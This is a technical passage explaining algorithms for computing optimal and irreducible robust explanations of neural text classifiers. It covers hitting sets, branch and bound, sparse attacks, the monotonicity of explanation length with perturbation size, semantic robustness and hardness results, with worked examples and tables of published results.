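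The costs affect only which hitting set the algorithm proposes. A counterexample found under one cost function is still a counterexample under any other, so a user trying several cost functions on the same text can start each new search from the counterexamples already collected. These also remain valid if the perturbation sets grow, because every alteration allowed before is still allowed.

The four lists in the second table are the smallest groups of words that can flip the class, and they determine all the irreducible explanations. The hitting sets from which no word can be removed are {not, bad}, {not, film} and {a, bad, film}, the same three explanations as before. *On Finding Minimum Satisfying Assignments* (Ignatiev, Previti and Marques-Silva, 2016) states this duality for logical formulas in general. The duality also works in reverse, so the smallest class-flipping groups are the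 irreducible hitting sets of the explanations.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the same idea to find or approximate the smallest *circuit*, a part of a network that is enough to reproduce some behaviour. Instead of counterexamples, it collects "blocking sets", parts of the network that every working circuit must overlap.

### Why counterexamples should change few words

Every counterexample in the two tables changed only two words, the minimum for this review. In practice, a verifier may well return a counterexample that changes every word it is allowed to.

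In the four-word review with equal costs, such counterexamples would make the search much slower. The first would change all four words, and {not} would hit it. With *not* fixed, the next counterexample would change the other three words, and {a} would hit both lists. The algorithm would try all four single words before any pair, and could then try all four non-robust pairs before reaching a robust one. The search would therefore take six to ten calls to the verifier, compared with three in the first table.

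Short lists of changed words help because they rule out more subsets. In a 25-word text, a counterexample that changes two words rules out every subset containing neither of them, or a quarter of all subsets. A counterexample that changes 20 words rules out only 32 of the more than 33 million subsets.

If a counterexample changes a single word, that word must be in every robust explanation. The name *Derrida* in the bias test above is such a word. Ignatiev and colleagues tested a version of their program that starts from lists of such words. Finding all of them in a text would take one call per word, each with only that word free to change.

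One way to get short lists is to shorten those the verifier returns. For a text, this could mean restoring the changed words one at a time and running the network after each to check whether the class still differs. Ignatiev, Morgado and Marques-Silva (2016), in *Propositional Abduction with Implicit Hitting Sets*, tried the equivalent for logical formulas. To save time, they applied it to only a fifth of the items in each list, starting with the cheapest.

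It made little difference there. Together with 100 short lists supplied at the start, it raised the number of problems solved from 318 to 321 out of 847 with equal weights, and from 387 to 398 out of 795 with unequal weights. Ignatiev and colleagues also found that their algorithm clearly outperformed an older one with equal weights, but barely did so with unequal weights. They attribute this to their MaxSAT solver, which lacked the usual techniques for handling weights. So setting a different cost for each word may also slow step 1.

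### Sparse attacks

La Malfa and colleagues found that the plain hitting set algorithm often failed to finish in a reasonable time, especially with large perturbation sets. They look for short counterexamples directly, using a random search for *sparse adversarial attacks*, instead of shortening the ones the verifier finds. An adversarial attack is a small change to an input that changes a network's prediction, and a sparse one alters only a few parts of the input.

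The search starts with some number k of words to change. It picks many random groups of k words from outside the current proposal and attacks each group with the *fast gradient sign method*. This method calculates whether raising or lowering each number in the input would weaken the prediction more, then moves the number a fixed distance in that direction. The search discards any attack that leaves the perturbation sets or doesn't change the predicted class. If any attacks remain, it saves the one that weakens the prediction most and tries again with k − 1 words. If none remain, it tries new random groups of k words, up to a fixed number of attempts.

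The random search doesn't weaken the guarantee of optimality, because the proof requires only that each counterexample is an allowed alteration that changes the class, and running the network once is enough to confirm this. If the search fails, the algorithm can still use the verifier's own counterexample. Only the verifier can prove that a proposal is robust.

The attacks can also reduce the number of calls to the verifier. Each failed call can yield several short lists instead of one long one, so the next proposal has to satisfy more constraints and is more likely to be robust.

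### Branch and bound: freeing the most expensive words

The other algorithm comes from research on checking software. Dillig, Dillig and colleagues, in *Minimum Satisfying Assignments for SMT* (2012), wanted to explain to programmers why a tool had reported a possible error, using as few variables as possible. (SMT, short for satisfiability modulo theories, is the problem of deciding whether a formula that combines logic with something else, such as arithmetic, can be true.)

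A *minimum satisfying assignment* gives values to the cheapest set of variables that makes a formula true whatever values the other variables take. Dillig and colleagues give the example "x + y + w > 0 or x + y + z + w < 5", where all the variables are whole numbers. Setting z to 0 is enough. If x + y + w is positive, the first part is true. If not, the sum in the second part is at most 0, so that part is true.

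For a text classifier, the formula means that the network predicts the original class if every word is in its perturbation set. An explanation is an assignment that can only give the words it keeps their original embeddings. In the arithmetic example, if the input had x, y and w at −1 and z at 5, we couldn't set z to 0, so the only explanation would be all four variables.

Dillig and colleagues find the assignment by first finding the variables it leaves out, the *maximum universal subset*. This is the highest-cost set of variables that can take any values without making the formula false, provided the other variables have suitable values. For a text, it is the highest-cost set of words that can all vary within their perturbation sets without changing the class. An explanation's cost is the cost of the whole text minus the cost of the words left free, so freeing the highest-cost set gives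 the cheapest explanation.

The search considers one word at a time and splits into two branches, one where the word is free and one where it stays in the explanation. Two rules let it abandon branches early:

- If a group of words can flip the class, any larger group containing it can too. So when the verifier finds that the next word can't vary along with the words already free, the search skips every branch that frees them all.
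- The search remembers the most expensive set it has managed to free so far. If freeing every remaining candidate in a branch still couldn't beat that set, the search abandons the branch. This is the *bound*.

With equal costs and the words taken in order, the search makes seven calls to the verifier on "not a bad film":

| Words free | Largest drop | Class stays the same? | Cost of the best set so far |
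|---|---|---|---|
| not | 4 | yes | 1 |
| not, a | 5 | no | 1 |
| not, bad | 7 | no | 1 |
| not, film | 6 | no | 1 |
| a | 1 | yes | 1 |
| a, bad | 4 | yes | 2 |
| a, bad, film | 6 | no | 2 |

Of the two remaining branches, one frees *a* but not *bad*, and the other keeps both *not* and *a*. Neither could free more than two words, so the bound rules out both. The best set to free is {a, bad}, which leaves the explanation {not, film}. If the search had tried *film* before *bad*, it would have freed {a, film} and returned {not, bad}, which is also a shortest explanation and is the hitting set algorithm's answer in the first table.

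When *not* costs 3, the search needs only the first four calls. Freeing *not* gives a set that costs 3, and the other three words also cost 3 in total, so no set without *not* can cost less. The explanation is {a, bad, film}, the same as before.

An interrupted branch-and-bound search still leaves a usable explanation. The words in the best set found so far can vary without changing the prediction, so the remaining words form a robust explanation, although a cheaper one may exist. The cost of this explanation is an upper bound on the optimal cost, and the hitting set algorithm gives a lower bound. Running both algorithms for a fixed time would show how much cheaper an explanation could still be.

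Branch and bound can also exclude forbidden words without changing any costs. La Malfa and colleagues do this by treating those words as free to vary from the start.

### Choosing the order and discarding candidates

The order in which the search considers the words greatly affects the number of calls. In the second version of the example, where *not* costs 3, considering the lowest-cost words first (*a*, *bad*, *film*, then *not*) would take 13 calls instead of four. The search would find {a, bad}, with a cost of 2, but this bound is too low to rule out the branches in which *not* might be free.

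La Malfa and colleagues therefore consider the most expensive words first. When all words cost the same, this rule doesn't determine an order. Dillig and colleagues instead start with the variables most likely to be in the final assignment. These variables often can't be left free, so the search can skip the branches that free them. To guess which variables these are, Dillig and colleagues first find a rough solution with a faster method. This solution also provides an initial bound.

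La Malfa and colleagues add a *shrink* step. Whenever the search frees a word, it tests whether each remaining candidate could also vary, and discards those that couldn't. A discarded word would also fail in every deeper branch, where more words are free. In the 13-call search, *not* fails three times in branches where *a* is free. The shrink step would rule it out with one call, right after *a* is freed. It also tightens the bound, because discarded words no longer count towards what a branch could free. But it takes one call per candidate, so it can waste calls when most candidates pass.

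Dillig and colleagues tested their algorithm on about 400 formulas with up to about 40 variables. Without their improvements to the order and the pruning, the algorithm became impractical beyond about 18 variables. The hardest formulas were those whose minimum assignment used about 60% of the variables. For these, the improvements reduced the average time from 28.2 to 2.7 seconds.

Formulas with very small or very large assignments were easier to solve. When the assignment is small, the search soon frees many variables, and the bound rules out most other branches. When it is large, most attempts to free a variable fail, leaving little to explore. The same should hold for texts, so explanations of medium length are likely to take the longest to find.

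After either algorithm finds one ORE, a user may want the others with the same cost. La Malfa and colleagues suggest testing every combination of words with that cost. If all words cost the same, a five-word explanation of a 50-word text would require testing about 2.1 million combinations. The lists collected by the hitting set algorithm would reduce this number, because a combination that has no word from one of the lists can't be robust.

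### Which algorithm is faster?

La Malfa and colleagues give times for five short texts, with ε-balls as the perturbation sets and a limit of two hours:

| Text | ε | Hitting sets | Hitting sets with sparse attacks | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "insanely hilarious!" | 0.05 | 87.7 s | 8.7 s | 47.6 s |
| "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" | 0.05 | 115.0 s | 10.5 s | 0.4 s |
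| "this one is baaaaad movie!" | 0.05 | over 2 hours | 79.2 s | 0.8 s |
| "so your entire day was spent doing chores ay??!!" | 0.1 | over 2 hours | 1,520.8 s | 0.4 s |
| "I just seen ur tweetz plz write bak" | 0.05 | over 2 hours | 159.1 s | 930.8 s |

Sparse attacks made the hitting set algorithm about ten times faster on the first two texts and let it finish on the other three. La Malfa and colleagues chose these texts to show what the attacks made possible, so the typical speedup may be smaller.

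Branch and bound was faster than the improved hitting set algorithm on three of the five texts, and on the tweet about chores it was more than 3,000 times faster. On the other two it was five to six times slower. It was also faster on average at each radius La Malfa and colleagues tested.

One likely reason is that the hitting set algorithm begins by letting every word vary and fixes more words as it finds counterexamples, whereas branch and bound begins by letting only one word vary, which gives the verifier a much smaller set of inputs to examine. But this alone doesn't explain why branch and bound took over 15 minutes on the last tweet.

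A user who doesn't know which algorithm will be faster could run both at once and stop when either finishes. On these five texts, that would have given every answer in under three minutes, assuming the two programs didn't slow each other down.

On logical formulas, by contrast, the hitting set method did better. Ignatiev and colleagues compared their hitting set program with Mistral, the branch-and-bound program by Dillig and colleagues. The original 2012 formulas were too easy to show a difference between the two, so they combined each formula with a logic puzzle known to be hard. On the hardest version of one puzzle, the hitting set program solved 371 problems within an hour each, while Mistral solved nine. These problems were deliberately difficult and involved no neural network, so the results are weak evidence about performance on texts.

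The more recent experiments by Refaeli and colleagues do involve neural networks, and there a hitting set search often did worse than testing every subset:

| Dataset | Features | Inputs solved by testing every subset | Inputs solved by hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 154 of 154 | 72 of 154 |
| California Housing | 8 | 4,128 of 4,128 | 4,128 of 4,128 |
| Heart Disease | 13 | 14 of 61 | 8 of 61 |
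| German Credit | 20 | 0 of 200 | 23 of 200 |

The hitting set search did better than testing every subset only on German Credit, which has over a million subsets per input, and even there it solved fewer than one input in eight. On California Housing, where both methods solved every input, testing every subset took a median of 6.5 seconds and the hitting set search took 325 seconds. The shortest explanations on the two eight-feature datasets contained only about one feature on average, so a search that starts with the smallest subsets could stop almost immediately.

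## How explanations lengthen as the guarantee widens

The guarantee of an optimal robust explanation holds only inside the perturbation sets, so a cautious user will want large ones. But larger sets give the left-out words more ways to change the prediction, so the explanation usually has to keep more words. The optimal explanation ranges from empty, when the sets are small enough, to perhaps the whole text, when they are large enough.

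### Why a wider guarantee never costs less

Suppose a user replaces every word's perturbation set with a larger set that contains it. The cost of the cheapest robust explanation can then stay the same or rise, but it can't fall:

1. Take any explanation E. The new sets allow every alteration that the old sets allowed, because the words in E stay fixed in both cases and every other word can still take all its old values.
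2. If E is robust for the new sets, the prediction is the same for all the new alterations, which include the old ones. So E is also robust for the old sets.
3. Enlarging the sets can therefore remove explanations from the list of robust ones but never add any. The cheapest explanation left on the list can't cost less than the cheapest one on the original list.

The proof works for any classifier and any cost function. It applies to ε-balls, because a ball contains every smaller ball with the same centre, and to nearest-neighbour boxes, because the 20 nearest words include the 10 nearest. It can't be used to compare a ball with a box unless one contains the other.

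We can imitate larger perturbation sets in "not a bad film" by multiplying all four drops by the same number. A total drop of 5 still flips the class.

| Drops multiplied by | not | a | bad | film | Shortest robust explanations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | any single word | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | {not, bad}, {not, film} | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 | {not, a, bad}, {not, bad, film} | 3 |
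| 5 | 20 | 5 | 15 | 10 | the whole review | 4 |

The explanation's length rises in steps. Three words are enough for any multiplier from about 1.67 to just under 5, so raising the multiplier from 2 to 4 strengthens the guarantee without lengthening the explanation, while raising it from 1.6 to 1.7 adds a word.

The length can also jump by more than one. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, use a classifier with three numerical inputs that predicts class 1 if x₁ is between 0 and 2 and 4x₁ is at least x₂ + x₃. They explain its prediction for the input (1, 1, 1), limiting the sum of the changes to the three numbers. When the limit is from 1 to 2, fixing x₁ is enough. Above 2, changing x₂ or x₃ alone can flip the class, so the explanation grows from one input to all three.

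A user can't always get the new explanation by adding words to the old one. At a multiplier of 0.5, {a} is one of the shortest explanations, but at 1, neither of the shortest explanations contains *a*.

With unequal costs, a wider guarantee can even shorten the explanation. If *not* costs 3 and the other words cost 1 each, the optimal explanation for the original drops is {a, bad, film}, which costs 3. If the drops are multiplied by 1.3, *not* can flip the class by itself, so every robust explanation must contain it. The optimal explanation is then {not, bad}, which costs 4 but is one word shorter.

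Huang and Marques-Silva state that the number of irreducible explanations never falls as the distance grows. The four-word review is a counterexample, with four irreducible explanations at a multiplier of 0.5, then three, two and one as the multiplier increases.

### Measured lengths and running times

La Malfa and colleagues report the following results for ε-balls, with times in seconds:

| ε | Explanation length | Branch and bound | Hitting sets |
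|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 ± 5 | 8 ± 8 | 64 ± 64 |
| 0.05 | 5.5 ± 4.5 | 176 ± 176 | 340 ± 335 |
| 0.1 | 7.5 ± 2.5 | 2,540 ± 2,539 | 3,563 ± 3,536 |

If the first number in each cell is a mean, the average explanation grew by half from the smallest radius to the largest, while the average time grew more than 300-fold for branch and bound and 56-fold for hitting sets. But the spreads are nearly as large as the means, except for length at the largest radius.

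La Malfa and colleagues don't define the ± figures, which look like half the difference between the smallest and largest values. If so, the lengths ran from 0 to 10 words, then from 1 to 10, then from 5 to 10. The slowest hitting set search would have taken 7,099 seconds, just under the two-hour limit they used for their other timings. Averaging only two texts per row would also produce this pattern. Either way, the table supports only the rough conclusion that explanations get longer and searches get much slower as ε grows.

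La Malfa and colleagues also tracked the explanations of two film reviews as ε and k increased, using a fully connected network with 50 input words. The network classified one review correctly and misclassified the other, a positive one, as negative. Both explanations grew, but the search ran out of time for some values of ε. The monotonicity proof can bound the missing lengths. If the shortest explanation has four words at one radius and six at a larger one, it must have four to six words at every radius in between.

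For the *Lord of the Rings* review mentioned earlier, only the whole text is robust at ε = 0.1, so perturbing any one of its ten words within this radius can flip the class. Those ten include *of* twice and *the* three times. No reader would call *of* or *the* a reason for the prediction, and their presence in the explanation shows how easily the network changes its answer at this radius.

A related measure is the *maximal safe radius* of a group of words, the largest ε at which no change to those words alters the predicted class. An explanation is robust as long as ε doesn't exceed the maximal safe radius of the words it leaves out. Computing this radius exactly is too slow for realistic networks, so La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*, calculated a guaranteed lower bound for single words. Averaged over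 100 film reviews and expressed as a fraction of the embedding's diameter, the bound was 0.278 when each word was represented by five numbers, about half that with ten, 0.023 with 25 and 0.002 with 100.

These figures are for embeddings trained on the classification task, as in the 2021 experiments, which used five numbers per word. With the larger embeddings that most systems use, explanations at the same relative radius could be much longer. But the bounds may also become looser as the embeddings grow, so the method of calculation could account for some of the decline. At the other extreme, the 2020 paper proves that some words in IMDB reviews can be replaced with any other word without changing the prediction. An explanation could leave out any one of these words at any radius, but not necessarily several together.

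Experiments outside text show the same trend. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), the average explanation of a handwritten digit grew from 88 to 219 pixels as the radius went from 0.008 to 0.012. The average rose at every step, but the spread was again large: 114 pixels at the smallest radius and 142 at the largest. Bassan and colleagues found that explanations of neural additive models generally grew with ε too. At ε = 0.01, two of their datasets had too few inputs with a non-trivial explanation to give a proper average, presumably because the empty explanation was usually enough.

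### What the guarantee covers in real sentences

Someone who hears that a prediction holds "whatever happens to the other words" will probably imagine other sentences. With nearest-neighbour boxes, the proof covers every sentence made from the listed substitutes, but the explanation may be longer than is needed to cover those sentences alone.

If a verifier could test only the real substitutes, and not the points in the box that match no word, it would check fewer alterations, and by the monotonicity proof the lowest-cost explanation would have the same cost or a lower one. In the four-word review, suppose the drop of 4 for *not* occurs only at a corner of its box, and no real substitute for *not* lowers the score by more than 1. The largest drops for real words are then 1, 1, 3 and 2, and {bad} is robust by itself, because the other three words can lower the score by only 4. An explanation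 computed from the box would still need two words. The cost of an explanation from a box is therefore an upper limit on the cost required for the real substitutes.

Even a perfect list of substitutes would cover only sentences of the same length, with the explanation's words in the same positions. The explanation {not, bad} does not guarantee the prediction for "a film that is not bad", where the words have moved, or for "an enjoyable comedy", which contains neither word. Nor does it for "not a bad film, just a pointless one", even though that sentence contains the whole original review. A network with a fixed input length needs padding after a short text, and the guarantee would cover added words only if their embeddings lay inside the padding's perturbation sets.

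### The case for semantic robustness

In the same year as the paper on optimal robust explanations, two of its authors criticised the kind of robustness on which it relies. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, argue that researchers had borrowed it from computer vision, where it makes more sense. They have three main objections:

- Language is discrete, so a point that is not a word can limit how large a region a verifier is able to prove safe.
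- Replacing words one at a time tests very little of a network's grasp of language. A proof for "the movie was good" may extend to "the film was nice" but not to "an enjoyable thriller".
- Embeddings often place *good* and *bad* close together. A network that gives the same answer for both is robust in this sense, and wrong.

They propose *semantic robustness* as an alternative. Instead of a distance, the tester chooses a linguistic rule, such as negating a sentence, and uses it to generate new texts with known correct labels. A network is semantically robust to the rule if its average accuracy on the new texts is at most a small amount τ below its normal accuracy. The prediction should sometimes change, as when the rule turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good".

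To test this, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska trained 20 networks of each of four types on film reviews and gave them sentences from templates, such as "This thriller movie is not very bad". They then retrained the networks with additional examples of negation. The table gives average accuracies:

| Type of network | Ordinary reviews | Negation | Negation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
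| Convolutional | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| LSTM (reads words in sequence) | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Self-attention | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Random guessing would score about 0.5 on negation, so the networks had apparently learned to react to words like *bad* and largely ignore *not*. BERT, which was about as accurate on ordinary reviews, scored 0.79 on the negation templates. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska suspect that its extensive pre-training matters more than its depth.

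The 2021 explanations were for fully connected and convolutional networks, the two types that did worst here. The proofs behind those explanations are valid whether or not the networks handle negation correctly.

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also tested networks trained to be robust in the usual sense. The training method, *interval bound propagation*, calculates how far a network's outputs could move when its inputs vary within a box, and penalises the network if the class could change. They conclude that these networks did no better than ordinary ones on linguistic tests, and sometimes worse. For fully connected networks, accuracy on templates expressing mixed feelings fell from 0.47 to 0.29 or lower.

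La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's own results are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. Convolutional networks' scores on the negation templates rose from 0.38 to 0.50 at the smaller training radius and to 0.47 at the larger one, and the paper marks both gains as statistically significant. The radii were tiny, 0.001 and 0.01 in an embedding space about 3.17 across. The experiment shows that this training doesn't teach a network to handle negation reliably, but it provides little evidence about training with larger boxes.

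The objection about *good* and *bad* is much weaker for explanations. A robustness test checks whether a network gives similar texts the same prediction, so a substitute that reverses the meaning spoils the test. An explanation is meant to identify which words matter. If replacing *good* with *bad* would change the prediction, the explanation should include *good*, and a perturbation set that contains *bad* ensures that it does.

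Semantic robustness couldn't replace the verifier's test. It is an average over sample texts, so a network can pass while failing on some of them, and people or templates must supply the correct labels. It also isn't clear how to use it with a fixed subset of words, since a paraphrase may keep none of them.

The objection about paraphrases is harder to dismiss. The best reply is probably to keep the proof but change the box.

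### Boxes built from rewritten sentences

Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the mismatch between regions of the embedding space and real sentences the *embedding gap*. They measured it on questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and on questions that ask for medical advice. Their networks take one embedding per sentence instead of one per word.

For each question, they drew a box around its embedding and used a verifier called ERAN to check whether the class was provably the same throughout. They also rewrote the questions automatically by adding typing errors, dropping or repeating words, and changing word order and tense. For the medical questions, they also used a language model to rephrase them. They then counted how many of the rewritten sentences fell inside any of the boxes.

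| Box | Topic | Boxes proved safe | Rewritten sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.005 | robot | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| ε = 0.005 | medical | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| ε = 0.05 | robot | 0.00% | 38.47% |
| ε = 0.05 | medical | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Built from rewrites | robot | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Built from rewrites | medical | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest boxes were easy to verify but nearly useless, because they contained only ten of the 11,209 rewritten medical questions. The larger boxes, with ε = 0.05, contained many more sentences, but the verifier ERAN could verify very few of these boxes.

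The last two rows show the alternative proposed by Casadio and colleagues. They rewrite a sentence several times, rotate the space so that a box fits more closely, and draw the smallest box around the original and the new versions. For the robot questions, the average box had about the same volume as the box with ε = 0.05, yet the boxes contained more sentences. ERAN can fail to prove that a safe box is safe, so Casadio and colleagues repeated the test with Marabou, which proved 11.69% of the new boxes safe, compared with 1.79% for ε = 0.05. For the medical questions, the figures were 61.57% and 37.96%.

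The comparison slightly favours the new boxes, because the test sentences came from the same kinds of rewriting as the sentences used to build the boxes. The method also can't guarantee that a rewrite keeps the meaning. A language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the other party is human. A verifier could prove that a network gives both sentences the same class, even though that class would be wrong for the second.

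Proving a whole-sentence box safe is essentially the same as testing the empty explanation, because no word stays fixed. Testing longer explanations this way would require generating rewrites that keep the chosen words, for every subset the search considers. The network's input would also need separate numbers for each word, because a single sentence embedding has no separate part for each word that could be held fixed during verification. If the kept words can move around the sentence, "keeping a word" also needs a new definition.

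### Leaving out impossible inputs

Another way to bring the test closer to real texts is to add a *feasibility constraint*, which excludes some of the combinations of word changes that could never occur. Ordinary perturbation sets treat each word separately, so they allow every combination of individually permitted changes, however ungrammatical. With the constraint, an explanation has fewer alterations to withstand. By the monotonicity proof, applied in reverse, its minimum cost can only fall or stay the same.

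Suppose a grammar check rejects every version of "not a bad film" that changes both *bad* and *film*. If we keep only *not*, the score can now fall by at most 4, which happens when *a* and *bad* change. So {not} is robust, and the shortest explanation falls from two words to one.

*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) tested this on tabular data. In one example, a classifier predicts a high income for anyone who is married, and a low income for an unmarried man whose relationship status isn't "husband". For a separated man listed as "not in family", the explanation of the low-income prediction needs marital status, relationship and sex. But in the example data, every man listed as "not in family" is separated. If we accept this as a rule, relationship and sex determine marital status, so the explanation no longer needs marital status.

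Yu and colleagues mined rules like this automatically from the training data. For neural networks whose weights take only two values, the average size of the shortest explanation fell on all four datasets for which they give details:

| Dataset | Features in shortest explanation, no rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 7.51 | 3.00 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 4.40 | 2.79 |
| Lending | 4.36 | 2.49 |
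| Recidivism | 7.01 | 4.01 |

At the same time, the smallest groups of features that could flip the prediction grew from 1.40 to 2.15 on the income data. Many of the one-feature counterexamples had apparently relied on people who couldn't exist.

The shorter explanations are only as reliable as the rules. On average, a rule held for more than 99% of the test data, but Yu and colleagues extracted nearly 2,000 rules per dataset, so a real person could easily break one of them and fall outside the guarantee. Yu and colleagues provide a procedure that lists the rules each explanation depends on, so that a user can reject an explanation that relies on a doubtful rule.

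For text, the rules would be harder to obtain. We can use a language model to judge whether a sentence is plausible, but a verifier needs constraints on the embeddings that can be combined with its description of the network. Simple rules about pairs of words might be manageable, but a full grammar of English surely wouldn't be.

Constraints can also produce correct explanations that consist entirely of features the classifier ignores. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) describes a classifier with two yes-or-no features that uses only the first and predicts class 1 if it is "no". Suppose the second feature is always "yes" when the first is. For an input with "no" for both, fixing the second feature at "no" is then a sufficient explanation, because it forces the first to be "no". In a film review, keeping *Hayek* might similarly force the previous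 word to be *Salma*, and the explanation could be *Hayek* even if the network used only *Salma*.

Minimising length doesn't help choose between the two explanations, since each has one feature. Cooper and Amgoud prefer the explanation that applies to more of the possible inputs. In their example, the first feature is "no" in two of the three possible inputs and the second in only one, so they prefer the first. They prove that finding such explanations is much harder than finding ordinary ones. They therefore also define versions that check only a sample of the possible inputs. These are far easier to compute but can give conflicting explanations for different decisions.

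## Explanations that cannot be shortened but may not be the shortest

Both exact algorithms can be slow even on short texts. Finding an irreducible explanation takes only about one verifier call per word, but the explanation's length depends on the order in which the algorithm tests the words.

### Freeing one word at a time

The *deletion algorithm* that Ignatiev and colleagues used in 2018 starts with the whole text as the explanation and goes through the words in some order. For each word, the verifier checks whether the prediction still holds when this word and all the words freed so far vary. The algorithm frees the word if the verifier proves that the prediction holds, and keeps it in the explanation if the verifier finds a counterexample.

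One pass through the words is enough to produce an irreducible explanation. Suppose the algorithm keeps *bad* because of a counterexample that changes *bad* and some words the algorithm has already freed. Those words are still free at the end, so the counterexample still applies and *bad* can't be removed. The same is true of every other word the algorithm keeps.

A user can stop the algorithm at any point and still have a robust explanation, because the verifier has approved every removal so far. The algorithm can also start from a robust explanation found by another method and shorten it.

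In "not a bad film", the largest possible drops in the score are 4 for *not*, 1 for *a*, 3 for *bad* and 2 for *film*, and a total of 5 flips the class. The table shows what happens when the algorithm tests the words in reading order and in reverse:

| Reading order | Total drop | Decision | Reverse order | Total drop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 4 | free | film | 2 | free |
| a | 5 | keep | bad | 5 | keep |
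| bad | 7 | keep | a | 3 | free |
| film | 6 | keep | not | 7 | keep |

Trying to free the words in reading order gives the explanation {a, bad, film}, and reverse order gives {not, bad}. *Not* can vary only if every other word stays fixed, so the six of the 24 possible orders that start with *not* all give the three-word explanation. The other 18 split evenly between {not, bad} and {not, film}.

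The difference can be much larger in a longer text. Imagine a 20-word review in which one word can lower the score by 4.9 and each of the others by 0.2. If the algorithm tests the influential word first, it frees that word and has to keep the other 19 as the explanation. If it tests that word last, it frees the other 19, which together can lower the score by only 3.8, and keeps just that word as the explanation.

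The order therefore acts as an implicit cost function. The algorithm frees an early word whenever it can, however many later words it must then keep, which is the same as minimising cost when each word costs more than all later words combined. For reading order, *not*, *a*, *bad* and *film* could cost 8, 4, 2 and 1. The deletion algorithm's answer, {a, bad, film}, is then the cheapest at 7, compared with 9 for {not, film} and 10 for {not, bad}.

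A user who tests the words of a review from left to right favours keeping words near the end, probably without meaning to. A user can also obtain any irreducible explanation by testing all the words outside it first, so, as with costs, it makes sense to fix the order before seeing the results.

Ignatiev and colleagues saw the same effect in images of handwritten digits. When they tested pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, the explanation kept pixels at the bottom of the image and dropped those at the top. They acknowledge that such an explanation is logically correct but gives users no reasonable hint about why the network chose that digit. Testing the pixels farthest from the centre first, or the dark pixels first, gave different explanations of the same prediction.

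### How much longer than the shortest?

Ignatiev and colleagues compared the deletion algorithm with the hitting set algorithm on tabular data. Their networks had one hidden layer of 10 to 20 units, and left-out features could take any value. These are average sizes and times for some of the datasets:

| Dataset | Features | Irreducible | Time | Shortest | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 16 | 4.56 | 0.13 s | 3.46 | 0.25 s |
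| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 0.06 s | 9.39 | 2.89 s |
| Spect | 22 | 7.31 | 0.07 s | 6.44 | 0.67 s |
| Cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 0.32 s | 7.89 | 5.14 s |
| Glass | 9 | 7.82 | 0.15 s | 7.68 | 0.29 s |

On the nine datasets with figures for both, irreducible explanations were on average between 2% and 32% longer than the shortest ones. On three others, the search for shortest explanations did not finish all the inputs within 1,800 seconds. That limit covered a whole dataset of up to 691 inputs, and many of them may therefore have been easy to solve.

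Images were much harder. The researchers trained similarly small networks to tell two handwritten digits apart in 784-pixel images from the MNIST collection. The deletion algorithm took about 53 seconds per image and kept 64% of the pixels on average. The hitting set algorithm did not find a shortest explanation for any image within an hour.

Ignatiev and colleagues conclude that irreducible explanations are usually only slightly longer than the shortest ones, whose advantage "seems questionable" given the extra time needed to find them. But their setting left little room for a large difference, because allowing unbounded changes to the other features makes even the shortest explanations long. On the glass data, the shortest explanations used an average of 7.68 of the nine features, so irreducible ones could not be much longer.

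The 2026 experiments on neural additive models, which limited changes to a small radius, found a much larger gap. For these models, Bassan and colleagues can compute the shortest explanation with the ranking method mentioned earlier. They use a verifier to bound each input's effect and tighten the bounds until the ranking is certain. They then find the cut-off by binary search, which takes about ten calls on the full model even for 1,000 inputs.

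They compared these shortest explanations with the deletion algorithm's results for two orders. One was a fixed listing of the features, and the other put the features with the least apparent influence first. The table gives average sizes on tabular data, with times in brackets:

| Dataset | Shortest | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, least influential first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.00 (36 s) | 16.58 (635 s) | 16.27 (637 s) |
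| Credit | 3.76 (133 s) | 12.42 (474 s) | 3.82 (408 s) |
| FICO HELOC | 5.59 (318 s) | 15.60 (146 s) | 9.45 (250 s) |

On the breast cancer data, the irreducible explanations were about four times as long as the shortest ones, whatever deletion order the algorithm used. On the credit data, a good order made them almost as short as possible. The deletion algorithm's output doesn't show which case applies because, unlike a hitting set search, the algorithm never computes a lower bound on the length.

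The verifier matters here even though each input has its own small network that is easy to plot. Bassan and colleagues replaced each verifier call with 1,000 evenly spaced test values. On the credit data, this took five seconds instead of 133 and gave shorter explanations, but only 31% of them were robust, and on FICO HELOC only 25% were.

The length of an explanation also depends on the classifier. Shih and colleagues needed at least nine votes to explain why their classifier labelled one member of Congress a Republican. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same voting data and found irreducible explanations of three to five votes for the same member. They suggest that neural networks may generalise better, but the comparison involves different classifiers and only one voting record.

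### Why the shortest explanation is hard to find

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* how hard it is to find a shortest explanation of a ReLU network's prediction. Earlier proofs covered mainly binary inputs, but theirs also cover continuous ones, such as word embeddings. The difficulty depends on the test an explanation has to pass.

With masking, deciding whether some explanation has at most k words is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" is quick to check once someone supplies a solution. Here, one run of the classifier is enough to check a proposed set of k words, so the difficulty comes entirely from the number of possible subsets. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves them in time that grows only as a fixed power of the input size.

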